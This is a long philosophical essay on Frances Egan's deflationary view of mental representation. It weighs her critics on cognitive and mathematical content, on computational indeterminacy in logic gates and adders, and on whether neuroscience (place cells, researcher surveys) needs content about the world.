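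The example also raises a difficulty for Egan. Suppose a shadow on a dark staircase on Earth triggers the state in Visua that normally responds to edges. If the state means "edge", it is mistaken, but if it means "edgedow", it is accurate. If convenience for readers determines the content, the publisher's choice of edition determines whether the mechanism has made a mistake. Egan can accept this, because she thinks a state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. It will be hard to accept for anyone who believes that people really misjudge staircases, whatever is in the textbooks. The thought experiment therefore illustrates Egan's account more than it supports it, and the support has to come from her argument that no natural relation singles out one content.

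A similar problem affects Egan's comparison between contents and numbers. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, the rivers on Twin Earth contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Oscar, on Earth, thinks about water, while his duplicate on Twin Earth thinks about the other liquid, "twater". Egan suggests that the two contents pick out the same underlying cause of behaviour in both twins, just as 212 on the Fahrenheit scale and 100 on the Celsius scale pick out the same temperature.

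The 2025 *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* objects that 212 °F and 100 °C refer to the same property, the boiling point of water, whereas "water" and "twater" refer to different substances. The objection also applies to Visua, because a state can be accurate under "edgedow" and mistaken under "edge", whereas a reading of 212 °F is correct whenever a reading of 100 °C is. Still, Egan needs the comparison only to show that two descriptions can pick out one internal state, and the objection does not affect that point.

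The review then argues that Egan must classify mental states either by what is inside the head or by their relations to the environment, and that the second option would undermine her account. She can take the first option for mechanisms like Visua, since her classification by function, algorithm and hardware depends only on what is inside. The first option is harder to take for beliefs. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that Oscar and his twin are in different mental states because they live in different environments.

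### Undecided content and absent content

Egan argues that no natural relation singles out one content. Orlandi, siding with William Ramsey, replies that we may be unable to specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends entirely on our explanatory interests. Similarly, nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends and the valley begins, but the mountain exists and its location doesn't depend on cartographers' decisions.

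A reader of the Brains Blog made a related objection to the claim that people always have pragmatic reasons for attributing content. The reader argued that these reasons have no bearing on whether the attribution is true. A doctor might look for measles only because an insurer asked for a diagnosis, but the patient could still have measles. Egan answered that this denies her view, which she said her book defends in detail. But the reader was right that pragmatic reasons alone don't settle whether an attribution is true, so the argument from indeterminacy has to show that there is no independent fact that would make the attribution true.

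The best answer available to Egan begins by distinguishing indeterminacy from ignorance. A doctor who is unsure about a diagnosis can run another test, but even if physiologists knew everything about the causes and effects of the frog's neural firing, its wiring and its evolutionary history, "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" would each still fit one good way of explaining the frog's behaviour. Neander and Shea would say that the facts do favour one candidate, though they disagree about which. Egan can argue that each of them has given priority to a different question.

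Egan can agree with Orlandi that some attributions of content are better than others. Orlandi says that whether a content is plausible depends on how the mechanism works and on the system and environment it works in. Egan describes the things a vehicle responds to as "objective determinants of content, not content itself". They rule out share prices as the content of the frog's firing, for example. So she does not think that content depends *entirely* on explanatory interests. In her view, she differs from realists over whether the objective determinants are enough to fix content on their own.

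A realist could still say, as Bergman does, that the frog's state has a real but imprecise content. In the table of the frog's possible mistakes, firing at a fly is accurate under all three contents, and firing caused by an electrode is mistaken under all three. Only the results for the beetle and the pellet depend on which of the three is assigned. The realist could therefore say that the frog's cell is sometimes right and sometimes wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, with borderline cases in between. This requires a reason to exclude contents such as "anything that makes the cell fire", under which even the electrode case would be accurate, and tracking theories try to supply one.

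Egan could reply that scientists assign precise contents, such as "edge" or "small dark moving thing", and that the extra precision comes from the scientists. She could add that the ecological component already covers whatever the candidate contents have in common, since it describes how the firing normally correlates with flies, food and small dark things. But the realist can ask why these correlations, combined with the right kind of use, should not count as content. To answer, Egan must also argue that calling them content adds nothing to the explanation. The indeterminacy of the frog's case supports her claim that precise contents depend on explanatory interests, but it does not by itself show that the cell has no content at all when nobody is explaining anything.

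### Could the same state have meant something else?

Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she claims that content is not essential. Egan argues that the same kind of state could have had a different content in a different system. But this assumes that a state with a different content would still be the same kind of state, which someone who thinks content is essential would deny.

In her exchange on the Brains Blog, Egan restricted her claim that content is inessential to cover only mental states as science and ordinary practice classify them. The question is then how the sciences classify them. Egan's best evidence is that computational scientists classify mechanisms by the mathematical functions they compute. But neuroscientists also speak of "place cells" and "head-direction cells", which seem to be classifications by content. Egan replies that head-direction cells are named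 for what they *respond* to. Scientists can classify cells this way without settling whether the cells also represent the same things.

Even if Egan is right about classification, the states may still have genuine content. As Orlandi points out, a state in a toad could have genuine meaning even if the same kind of state would have meant something else in another system. A white house is really white even though it could have been green. Many tracking theorists can accept that a state's content is not essential to it, because they think content depends on the state's history or surroundings, and a physical duplicate could have had a different history. Egan's claim that content is not essential is therefore a problem mainly for Fodor, who thought that cognitive science explains behaviour using states that have their contents essentially. Against Millikan or Shea, Egan has to rely on the claim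 that no special relation fixes content.

### How the view differs from its rivals

Egan calls the view she associates with Fodor "Hyper Representationalism." On this view, states have their contents essentially, they can misrepresent, and a privileged natural relation fixes what they represent. Of these claims, Egan accepts only that states can misrepresent, and only relative to a cognitive task.

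The linguist Noam Chomsky goes much further than Egan and holds that the notion of content has no place in theories of vision or language. He wrote that it is not meaningful to ask what the content of a person's internal representations is when they see a cube in an experiment, or whether a frog represents a fly or a moving dot. In his view, when scientists use the word "representation", they classify internal structures by their role in processing, without relating them to anything outside. Egan traces this idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. We can call something a "unicorn picture" to say what kind of picture it is, although there are no unicorns for it to depict.

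Egan raises two problems for Chomsky's view. First, intelligent systems have many kinds of internal states that play a role in processing, and surely not all of them are representations. Second, Chomsky cannot explain how a theory of internal structures is a theory of a capacity such as understanding speech, because we describe the capacity in terms of success and error. Chomsky regards talk of error as a reflection of our parochial interests that has no place in science. Egan answers that science can reasonably try to explain the features of our experience that interest us, even if it turns out that those features "do not go very deep".

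Jacob asked how much Egan and Chomsky really disagree, since Chomsky also allows intentional language in the informal presentation of a theory. Egan and Chomsky agree that cognitive content is not part of the theory proper. In a passage of her book that Chirimuuta quotes, Egan grants that Chomsky is right in a sense, because notions like representation and content will eventually drop out of any naturalistic explanation. The main difference is that Egan thinks a gloss is needed to show that the theory has explained what it set out to explain, whereas Chomsky treats it as a dispensable aid. Egan also attributes mathematical content to the states in computational theories, and Chomsky does not.

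Fictionalists treat talk of representations as a useful fiction. Mark Sprevak has discussed this view of neural representations without endorsing it. Egan rejects it because representations are supposed to affect behaviour, and fictional objects cannot cause anything. This is a good reason not to call the *vehicles* fictions, but it is a weaker objection to someone who says that the firing is real and only its content is a fiction. Such a person would probably call "this cell represents a fly" false but useful, whereas Egan thinks the facts can justify the attribution for a given purpose. In practice, the two might accept all the same descriptions of the frog.

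Daniel Dennett's interpretivism starts from the behaviour of the whole system. We take what he called the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We might predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to protect its queen. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way, and there need not be a separate internal state for each belief. Egan says her view differs from interpretivism because the internal states she interprets have their causal roles independently of anyone's interpretation. Her view of everyday beliefs is closer to Dennett's. According to Orlandi, Egan thinks that our ordinary talk of beliefs carries no commitment about how the brain realizes them but does pick out real causes of behaviour.

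Some philosophers share Egan's pragmatism about content but not all of her views. Coelho Mollo defends what he calls deflationary realism, on which scientists apply to the brain a model taken from public representations such as maps. The model is idealized, so it fits the brain only in part. Shagrir lists Coelho Mollo among the philosophers who think a computational theory doesn't have to assign even mathematical content. Mace and Roskies cite Rosa Cao and Mazviita Chirimuuta as pragmatists about both vehicles and contents. On such views, scientists' purposes also affect which parts or patterns of brain activity count as vehicles.

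Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, agrees with Egan that scientists' talk of representation does not commit them to a special relation, but denies that this is a reason to be deflationary about representation outside science. Following Sellars, she distinguishes the "space of causes", which science describes, from the "space of reasons", in which people justify and criticise what they think. She argues that because science describes only causal relations, its failure to find intentional ones does not show that they are less real. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, answers that her own account does not force a choice between the scientific picture of people and the everyday one. She also doubts that the two spaces can be cleanly separated, because we ordinarily cite people's beliefs both as causes of their actions and as reasons for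 them.

The table compares these views on cognitive content.

| View | Are the vehicles real? | Is the content real? | What fixes the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Yes, as inner symbols | Yes, and it is essential to the state | A natural relation |
| Egan | Yes | Only relative to a gloss | Tracking and use, together with explanatory interests |
| Chomsky | Yes, as internal structures | No | Nothing |
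| Fictionalism | The neural activity is real | No, it is a useful fiction | What makes the fiction useful |
| Dennett | The view does not require them | Yes, as a pattern in behaviour | The interpretation that best predicts the system as a rational agent |
| Coelho Mollo | Yes | As part of an idealized model | How scientists use the model to explain |
| Cao and Chirimuuta, as Mace and Roskies classify them | Partly dependent on scientists' purposes | For science, dependent on scientists' purposes | Those purposes |

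Egan is a realist about vehicles but treats content as partly dependent on explanatory interests. This combination is unusual, and several critics doubt that it is stable. In *Defending Representation Realism*, Ramsey (2021) argues that each of three versions of deflationism either misdescribes scientific practice or amounts to realism or eliminativism. Mace and Roskies expect Egan's view to turn into either full realism or pragmatism about vehicles as well as contents. Egan replies that she has separate reasons for the two parts of her view. She is a realist about vehicles because well-confirmed theories identify them by their causal roles, and a pragmatist about content because those roles do not determine which of the candidate contents a vehicle has.

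## Whether mathematical content is determinate, and whether it is content

Egan holds that what a state represents in the world depends partly on theorists' purposes, so she keeps that kind of content out of the theory proper. She cannot do the same with mathematical content, because the claim that a mechanism computes one mathematical function and not another is part of the theory proper. If nothing settles which function a mechanism computes, her realism about computation is hard to defend.

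In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin argues that nothing settles which mathematical content a state has. Egan faults tracking theories for failing to assign determinate contents in purely natural terms, and Facchin holds mathematical content to the same standard. He also argues, from the errors of image-recognition networks, that mathematical content cannot always explain mistakes.

Since tracking relations cannot connect voltages with numbers, Facchin suggests that Egan's best option is to say that a voltage represents a number because an interpretation function pairs the two. This account satisfies the naturalistic constraint, because a device can be interpretable as adding even if nobody ever interprets it. But a device can usually be interpreted in many ways.

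### An adder read three ways

A device that adds two numbers from 1 to 9 has outputs from 2 to 18. Facchin pairs its input states with the first nine presidents of the United States, and its output states with the second to the eighteenth, John Adams to Ulysses Grant. When the device goes from the states for 7 and 9 to the state for 16, it also goes from the states for Jackson and Harrison to the state for Lincoln. Both readings group the physical states into the same vehicles, so the realization function cannot determine which one applies.

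Egan answers Facchin in her 2025 book. According to Shagrir, she dismisses such deviant interpretations because they explain nothing, whereas mathematical content serves to characterize the causal organization behind a cognitive capacity. This reply works well against the presidential interpretation. Nobody could work out what the device does with Jackson and Harrison without first converting them to 7 and 9, so the interpretation can be used to predict the device's behavior only by way of addition.

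Egan's test works less well against a more useful rival interpretation. The adder described earlier had three voltages that stood for 2, 3 and 5. We could instead pair them with 4, 8 and 32, which are 2², 2³ and 2⁵. Because 4 × 8 = 32, and adding exponents always multiplies the powers, the device now multiplies. This reading is not deviant, since a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths in the same way. Whether "adds" or "multiplies" is the more explanatory description of such a device depends on what people or other mechanisms use it for, so applying Egan's test requires looking beyond the device itself.

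### The gate that is both AND and OR

Facchin's other example is a logic gate, a circuit that takes two inputs and produces one output. Each input and output can be in one of two states, @ or #. The gate produces @ if both inputs are @, and # otherwise. The last two columns of the table show its behaviour interpreted in terms of truth and falsity.

| Inputs | Output | If @ is true and # is false | If @ is false and # is true |
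|---|---|---|---|
| @, @ | @ | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| @, # | # | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| #, @ | # | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| #, # | # | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The third column is the truth table for AND, which gives "true" only when both inputs are true. The fourth is the truth table for OR, which gives "true" when at least one input is true. Nothing about the gate makes one column a better description of it than the other.

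Facchin argues that the rest of the circuit cannot settle which function the gate computes, because however many parts we add, we can always swap the two truth values throughout and still have some function, though perhaps one that interests nobody. Suppose we feed the gate's output into an inverter, which turns @ into # and # into @. The combined circuit produces # when both inputs are @, and otherwise produces @. If @ is true, this is NAND, which gives "false" only when both inputs are true. If @ is false, it is NOR, which gives "true" only when both inputs are false.

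The inverter also shows that a determinate function does not guarantee determinate contents. If we assign only truth values to its states, it computes negation whichever way we assign them, so @ could stand for either true or false. The brain mechanisms that Egan discusses have the same feature. In the reaching example, the subtraction was (30, 20) − (10, 5) = (20, 15). If we double every number, we get (60, 40) − (20, 10) = (40, 30), which is still vector subtraction. The edge filter's outputs also double when we double its inputs. So the function can stay the same while the mathematical content of every state changes, although Egan had argued that a mechanism could not have had different mathematical contents.

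Facchin considers the idea that the gate computes AND, and that this is a basic fact with no further explanation. But an engineer could still build the gate into a machine as an OR gate, and it would work perfectly, so the basic fact would make no difference to anything the gate did.

Still, relabelling does not make every description equally good. The gate gives one output for one of its four input pairs and the other output for the remaining three. However we assign the truth values, it will never compute "exactly one of the inputs is true", which gives each output for two pairs. The causal facts therefore rule out most functions, even if they leave several possible.

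### Does everything compute?

Facchin also raises a worry that the explanation is circular. If describing a device as adding is the same as interpreting its states as numbers, as Egan held in *How to Think about Mental Content*, the device seems to add because its states represent numbers. But on the interpretational view, its states represent numbers because its transitions correspond to addition.

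Cummins's solution was to explain computation before representation. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, recommends the same order for mental representation in general. Egan's recent statements fit this solution, since Egan now treats the representational description as a trivial consequence of the computational one. This order breaks the circle but requires an account of computing that does not mention representation. Philosophers of computation also need one because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out, nobody can test a computational theory of something without knowing what counts as a computation in a physical system.

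On the simplest account, a system computes a function if its causal transitions match the function under some mapping. This leads to pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes something. Facchin's argument for this view applies even to a rock. Consider an abstract machine that has a single state, x, takes no input and always stays in x. If every physical state the rock is ever in is mapped to x, then any change in the rock is a transition from x to x, so the rock computes the function that takes x to x. If systems represent the arguments and values of whatever they compute, the rock and every other physical system represent x.

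Egan could reply that scientists describe something as computing only when they want to explain a cognitive capacity, and a rock has none. Facchin answers that cognitive scientists now study plants, bacteria and even certain materials, so this restriction still counts too many things as computing. A better reply is that we learn nothing about the rock from describing it as computing, because the same description fits anything, whereas saying that a circuit adds rules out nearly everything else it might have done. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) begins from a similar contrast. People say that laptops and brains compute, but they seldom think to say so of stomachs, hurricanes or rocks.

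On this reply, the rock's computation is trivial, but its states still have mathematical content. Egan can hardly dismiss this problem, because she objected that Chomsky's notion of representation counted too many things as representations. Pancomputationalism would be less of a problem for her if a system could compute a function without thereby having content.

### One gate and two arms

In a January 2026 comment on Egan's book, Shagrir describes a case that is harder to dismiss as deviant. A gate gives a high output voltage unless both its inputs are low, so it behaves like Facchin's gate with "high" for # and "low" for @. Engineers can connect it in two ways to a robot arm that has one touch sensor on the left side of its gripping surface, another on the right, and a motor that moves it. In the first wiring, a touched sensor sends a high voltage and the arm moves when the gate's output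 is high. In the second, a touched sensor sends a low voltage and the arm moves when the output is low.

| Sides touched | First wiring: inputs → output | Arm | Second wiring: inputs → output | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | low, low → low | Still | high, high → high | Still |
| Left only | high, low → high | Moves | low, high → high | Still |
| Right only | low, high → high | Moves | high, low → high | Still |
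| Both | high, high → high | Moves | low, low → low | Moves |

The natural explanation of the arm's movement is that the gate computes OR in the first wiring and AND in the second. Neither function explains the movement in the other wiring. The gate is the same in both, so something outside it must make the difference. Shagrir thinks the obvious candidate is what the voltages represent. High voltages represent pressure on the surface in the first wiring, and low voltages do in the second. If so, content about the world helps to determine which function the gate computes. If content about the world is a gloss, as Egan holds, then the function computed is partly a gloss too.

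In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan accepts that external facts matter, but insists that they are causal facts about voltages, sensors and movements, not facts about what represents what. They may support a gloss on which the voltages represent pressure, but the gloss does not explain why the arm moves or make the gate the kind of computer it is. She says the gate's computational description is fully determinate once we specify how the gate behaves under different input voltages.

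Egan seems right that the wiring explains the arm's behaviour. Every movement can be predicted from the table, which contains no claims about representation, and any reason for saying that low voltages represent pressure in the second wiring would also come from the wiring. But her last step, the suggestion that the gate is an OR gate under some input voltages and an AND gate under others, is too quick. In the table, the gate receives both high and low voltages in both wirings and always responds to a given pair in the same way, so its behaviour under different voltages cannot be what makes it an OR gate in one wiring and an AND gate in the other.

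Egan holds that a mechanism computes the same function whatever its internal environment (the rest of the system it belongs to). Marr's filter, for example, would compute the same function in the ear. The wiring is the gate's internal environment. So if the wiring determines whether the gate computes AND or OR, Egan must accept either that the gate's function depends on its internal environment, or that the description of the gate that holds in every environment does not determine which of the two it computes.

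Shagrir adds that indeterminacy can affect the vehicles as well as their mathematical contents. In a standard example, a circuit distinguishes three voltage bands. It gives a low output when both inputs are low, a high output when both are high, and a middle output otherwise. If we group the middle band with the high one and count that group as true, the circuit computes OR. If we group the middle band with the low one and count only high as true, it computes AND. The two descriptions use different realization functions, which is a more serious problem for a realist about vehicles. Egan can reasonably reply that the circuit has three vehicles, because it responds differently to three bands, and that each two-band description is accurate but leaves out a difference the circuit is sensitive to.

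In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir connect computational indeterminacy with the question of whether mental content is causally irrelevant. Some philosophers infer that it is irrelevant from the premise that computations are insensitive to it.

### Answers that avoid content about the world

Philosophers who hold a mechanistic view of computation try to determine which function a system computes without appealing to representation. They say a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate a few types of state according to a rule that depends only on the differences between the types. This excludes rocks, which have no such function. But Facchin points out that it does not help with the gate, because the rule about @ and # is the same whether we say the gate computes AND or OR.

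The mechanist Gualtiero Piccinini also considers what immediately causes the gate's inputs and what its outputs immediately cause. This distinguishes the two wirings, since a touch produces a high voltage in one and a low voltage in the other. Shagrir replies that the indeterminacy can spread to the whole system, as in his first arm. The arm moves exactly when there is a touch on the left *or* on the right. In other words, it stays still exactly when the left side is clear *and* the right side is clear. The complete system of sensors, gate and arm therefore computes OR if we count touches and movements as "true", and AND if we count clear surfaces and stillness as "true".

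Shagrir's own solution faces a similar difficulty. In the first wiring, the voltage is high when there is pressure on one side of the surface and low when that side is clear. To conclude that the gate computes OR, we need a fact that makes its states represent pressure rather than its absence. Tracking theorists have been looking for decades for the same kind of fact about what the frog's visual states represent.

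Other teleological theorists, including Fresco, Artiga and Wolf in 2025, appeal to facts about the environment, as Shagrir notes. For the arm, the relevant fact might be that its designers wanted it to pull away from anything it touched, which would make movement the circuit's purpose and stillness just the absence of movement. Egan could accept this without saying that the voltages represent anything. But the function computed would then depend on the device's history or surroundings, which conflicts with her claim that a function-theoretic characterization leaves out both. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, sees a deeper tension in the teleological approach. Describing something as computing leaves out what its parts are made of, whereas biological functions depend on the physical properties of those parts. This suggests that nothing can have computing as its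 biological function.

Some mechanists drop the interpretation. Dewhurst, in *Individuation Without Representation*, disputes the argument that we need representation to say which computational states a system has. On such a view, the gate follows its rule for @ and #, and there is no further fact about whether it computes AND or OR. Shagrir thinks this would undermine Egan's approach, because it would make mathematical content a gloss, just as cognitive content is.

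Curtis-Trudel offers a compromise in which a system may implement several computations, but only one relative to each labelling scheme. Shagrir's gate computes OR if high is labelled true, and AND if low is. Shagrir suspects that answers of this kind, which appeal to an explanatory perspective, are not realist enough for Egan. Whether he is right depends on whether facts relative to a scheme can be real facts.

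### Do calculators literally add?

Kirchhoff doubts Egan's realism for a different reason. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he argues that philosophers who say the brain literally computes mistake features of scientists' models for features of the brain. He compares Marr's filter to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive by assuming that molecules exert no forces on one another. They use the law successfully for real gases without concluding that the assumption is true.

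Egan replies that people who use a model do not attribute all its features to its target. Colours on a map may show height or political territory, or may just make the map easier to read. We can apply her point to the gas. Physicists attribute to it a relation between pressure, volume and temperature, which roughly holds, but they do not attribute an absence of forces to it. The claim that part of the brain computes Marr's function can be approximately true in the same way.

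They then discussed whether a calculator adds. Kirchhoff objected that Egan's definition of adding relies on interpreting the calculator's states as numbers. He wrote that the calculator either adds or does not, and that if it adds only under an interpretation, Egan hasn't shown that it really does. Egan asked what more there could be to adding than having a causal organization that we can interpret in this way. "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world," she wrote. Kirchhoff answered that we may be able to interpret a system as computing a function even if it doesn't compute it.

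Part of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity between being interpreted and being interpretable. Egan means that a suitable mapping exists, which can be true before anyone finds it. Kirchhoff would be right to complain if Egan meant that a calculator adds only while someone is interpreting it. Kirchhoff's final point is stronger, since Facchin's and Shagrir's examples support it. If we can interpret one gate as computing either AND or OR, being interpretable as an AND gate does not make it an AND gate rather than an OR gate.

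Maley, in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, shares Egan's worry that, if Kirchhoff is right, no physical system computes. Kirchhoff's *Author's Reply to Corey Maley* denies this, because engineers can make a computer approximate Marr's filter as closely as they like. Kirchhoff maintains that we have no comparable evidence about nervous systems. But if a finite approximation is enough for a computer to compute, a cruder one could be enough for a brain. The remaining question is then how good the evidence is, and Egan agrees that it can be better for a computer, because we can know its mapping more securely.

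### The mass that is not about seven

If a device adds because a mapping exists, and several mappings always exist, it is still unclear what kind of fact we state when we say that the device adds. Orlandi reports that Egan, in her book, likens the relation between a mathematical model and a physical system to that between a numerical scale and the property it measures.

Suppose one stone has a mass of 7 grams and another has a mass of 5 grams. Together they balance a 12-gram weight, because masses combine the way numbers add. That shared structure makes the numbers useful, and nobody invented it. But the first stone does not refer to the number 7 or stand in any meaningful relation to it. Egan calls the number the mass's "numerical representative". In kilograms, the same stones have masses of 0.007 and 0.005, and the combined mass is 0.012, so neither 7 nor 0.007 is the first stone's real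 number.

This comparison gives Egan her best answer to much of the indeterminacy. The choice between (30, 20) and (60, 40) is like the choice between units, so it doesn't matter that no fact settles it. The comparison also helps explain why Egan now sees little point in asking whether a brain state really represents a specific vector. It makes Curtis-Trudel's compromise look less like a retreat from realism as well, because a stone's mass is 7 only relative to grams, but it is still a fact about the stone that its mass is 7 relative to grams.

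Choosing a function to describe a mechanism is only partly like choosing a unit of measurement. Changing from grams to kilograms leaves us measuring the same thing, whereas swapping true and false turns AND into OR, and replacing each number n with 2ⁿ turns addition into multiplication. So the causal organization fixes a pattern that several familiar functions share, and describing the mechanism as computing "OR" or as adding also reflects a choice of labels. Egan can still be a realist about the pattern, but she cannot say that the causal facts inside a mechanism always single out one function.

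Orlandi asks whether "mathematical content" should be called "content" if it is only a mapping. There are good reasons to think it should not. In measurement, the number represents the mass, but Egan's phrase implies that the physical state represents the number. On her own definition, a state with content can be inaccurate, but a mass of 7 grams cannot. An overheated adder can go into the wrong state, but that state is wrong by comparison with the function the adder normally computes or the one its designers wanted. We can call this a malfunction without saying that the adder has a false view about numbers.

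Dropping the word "content" would answer several objections. Facchin's requirements for a theory of content would no longer apply, and the rock's trivial computation would no more make it a representation than its mass does. But Egan would lose one of the differences between her view and Chomsky's, because without mathematical content the theory proper would contain no representations.

Egan called mathematical content essential in her 2014 paper, but in 2026 she gave a pragmatic rationale for attributing it. The two positions are compatible if the earlier one concerns a way of describing mechanisms. We cannot state a mass in grams without using a number, and we cannot describe a mechanism as subtracting vectors without assigning it vectors. But we choose to describe it that way because the description is useful. According to Orlandi, Egan's 2025 book still calls mathematical content essential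 to the *computational characterization* of the visual system, which supports this reading. On this reading, mathematical content is not essential to the states themselves, and mathematical and cognitive content are more alike than the 2014 paper suggested. The main remaining difference is that the mathematical description captures a pattern the mechanism would show in any environment, while the cognitive gloss depends on where the organism lives and what the theorist wants to explain.

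Orlandi reports that realists also ask why the mapping succeeds in predicting what the system does, and answer that the system really does compute with vehicles that have content. The stones suggest that a mapping can succeed without content, since their masses combine as numbers add although they are not about anything. But a brain mechanism's organization needs its own explanation. Presumably evolution and learning shaped the network that subtracts vectors as they did because its states varied with the positions of the hand and the target, so that subtracting them brought the hand to the cup. Egan counts that covariation as part of the ecological component. Realists think the same facts, or something close to them, make the states represent the hand and the cup.

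## Whether neuroscience can explain behaviour without content about the world

Egan thinks that once we know how states of the reaching network vary with the positions of the hand and the cup, we explain nothing more by saying that the states *represent* the hand and the cup, because the theory proper is already enough. Realists disagree, and her critics have answered with cases from neuroscience and psychology in which, they argue, removing the content removes part of the explanation.

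### Place cells

In the 1970s, neuroscientists recording from single cells in rats discovered that the hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers later found other cells that respond to spatial features. Grid cells fire at many places that form a regularly repeating pattern, head-direction cells fire when the rat's head points a certain way, and boundary cells fire near the edges of the space. All of these interact with place cells in the mechanism that rats use to navigate.

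The philosopher William Bechtel used this history in 2016 to argue that content is part of neuroscience and not just a gloss on it. On his account, neuroscientists first look for cells that fire more under certain conditions. They take those cells to represent the conditions, and study how later processes use the cells as stand-ins for the conditions to guide behaviour. As they learn more, they revise both the contents they assign and their view of which structures carry them. Bechtel concludes that "the goal of the research is to determine what content the representations have".

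Egan answers that the research aims to find out what makes a cell fire and how its firing affects what the animal does next. Once researchers know both, in her view, saying that the cell represents a place adds nothing of theoretical importance. She regards any earlier guesses about content as placeholders.

Suppose a rat has learned to turn left at a junction to reach food. An experimenter copies the landmarks around that junction to a second one, where the food is to the right. The place cell for the first junction now fires at the second, and the rat turns left and finds nothing. Bechtel could say that the cell misrepresented the rat as being at the first junction. Egan could say that the landmarks that normally make the cell fire at the first junction also made it fire at the second, and that the firing led to a left turn, which reaches food only from the first. Her description explains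 both the turn and the failure, and it predicts that the rat will turn left if the experimenter copies the landmarks to a third junction. Bechtel's description is shorter but adds no predictions.

Egan's answer is less convincing when a cell fires without its usual trigger. According to Vilarroya's (2017) *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, neuroscientists seem to require, among other things, that a neural representation can play its role whether or not the thing it represents is present. Suppose a rat's place cells fire in the order of a familiar route while the rat rests in its nest. A list of triggers does not explain what this firing has to do with the route, since the rat is not on it. Egan can reply that the same cells' activity normally varies with places along the route, and that their activity in the nest may affect which way the rat goes later. This reply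 relies on what the cells normally track, as well as on what is making them fire now, but Egan is entitled to such facts because the ecological component already includes them. A realist can still say that a cell with this normal correlation and this later use is exactly what scientists mean by a cell that represents a place.

### What researchers say they mean

Bechtel's argument depends on what neuroscientists are trying to find out, so it matters what they mean by "representation". In 2016 Vilarroya emailed 266 researchers who had published on place cells or on decoding brain scans and asked for their intuitive definition. Of the 102 who replied, all but one mentioned both something neural and something in the environment, and most could probably accept that a neural representation is a pattern of activity that stands for an environmental feature. But they described the relation differently.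 Some said that the activity points to the feature, while others said that it carries information about it, encodes it or maps it. The respondents largely agreed that there is no general theory of neural representation, and one wrote, "We don't know how the brain represents."

These answers show that neuroscientists use the idea of one thing standing for another, but not whether they think standing for something differs from responding to it. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested this more directly. They recruited 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers through blogs, mailing lists, social media and 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked. Each participant read a short description of an experiment in which part of the brain responded to pictures, for example of faces. They then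 rated six descriptions of the response from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three used terms that suggest aboutness ("representing", "being about" and "identifying"), two used causal terms ("responding" and "processing"), and one used "carrying information".

The survey consisted of four studies, and each examined a feature that philosophers often think matters to representation.

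| Study | What the participants read about | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single neuron, or a whole brain area | Whether the scale of the vehicle matters |
| 2 | An area that responds only to faces, or to faces and houses | Whether the response must be specific |
| 3 | An area that merely correlates with faces, or one that also contributes to a wider network | Whether the response must have a use |
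| 4 | An area for faces that once responds to a house | Whether researchers will call a response an error |

Favela and Machery found little difference between the disciplines. The participants were uncertain about which kinds of brain activity involve representations, and they preferred causal descriptions to representational ones.

This fits Egan's view that researchers are surest of the causal findings. But researchers who believe in neural representations would also be more confident that a brain area responds to faces than that it represents them, because the second claim is stronger. The preference for causal terms may therefore show only that scientists are cautious.

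Favela and Machery consider reforming the concept of representation or eliminating it from these sciences. In a commentary on their paper, Richmond (2023) thinks this relies on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts, and that the study's design does not suit its ultimate goal. Egan doesn't have to take a side, because an informal gloss can be useful even if nobody has a precise rule for when to apply it. Bechtel's position is more awkward, because if the research aims to determine what cells represent, it is surprising that researchers are so unsure which activity represents anything. In a discussion that Middlebrooks (2025) published as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Favela later asked whether neuroscientists even know what they mean by the word.

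### Finding the vehicles

Like Bechtel, Mace and Roskies appeal to the way researchers provisionally assign contents to neural signals and then adjust those assignments. An experimenter might start from a signal that correlates with a cue or with the animal's movement. The supposed vehicle may later change from a cell's average firing rate to the timing of its spikes, or from one cell to a population. Mace and Roskies think it is disingenuous to place content outside the theory when it is so central to finding what Egan says is real.

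In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan accepts that researchers need an experimental variable to look for, but denies that this variable is the signal's content. Suppose a light comes on and a cell fires a moment later. The experimenter can establish that the firing depends on the light before deciding whether the firing represents the light, a change in brightness or the approach of a reward. So the search requires a guess about what the signal correlates with, which researchers often express in terms of content.

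Mace and Roskies also grant that a finished theory might describe some piece of neural tissue in purely causal language. They object that an account of science based on the finished theory would ignore how scientists reach it. This is a fair objection to anyone who, like Egan, claims to describe scientific practice. However, it does not show that content explains what the tissue does, because thinking in terms of content could help scientists find the explanation without being part of it.

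In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace presents a problem that is more serious for Egan because it concerns the vehicles themselves. Mace starts from the idea that scientists have good reason to believe in something if they can find it again at other times, with other tools and in other individuals. Neuroscientists therefore need to tell when they have found the same vehicle twice, but it's often unclear what would make two patterns of activity the same. For example, researchers can genetically modify animals so that active neurons make a fluorescent protein, which shows which neurons were active during a particular behaviour. But the vehicle might be the arrangement of those neurons, their connections, or their effects on other parts of the brain. No two brains have exactly the same connections, so neuroscientists can't require an exact match.

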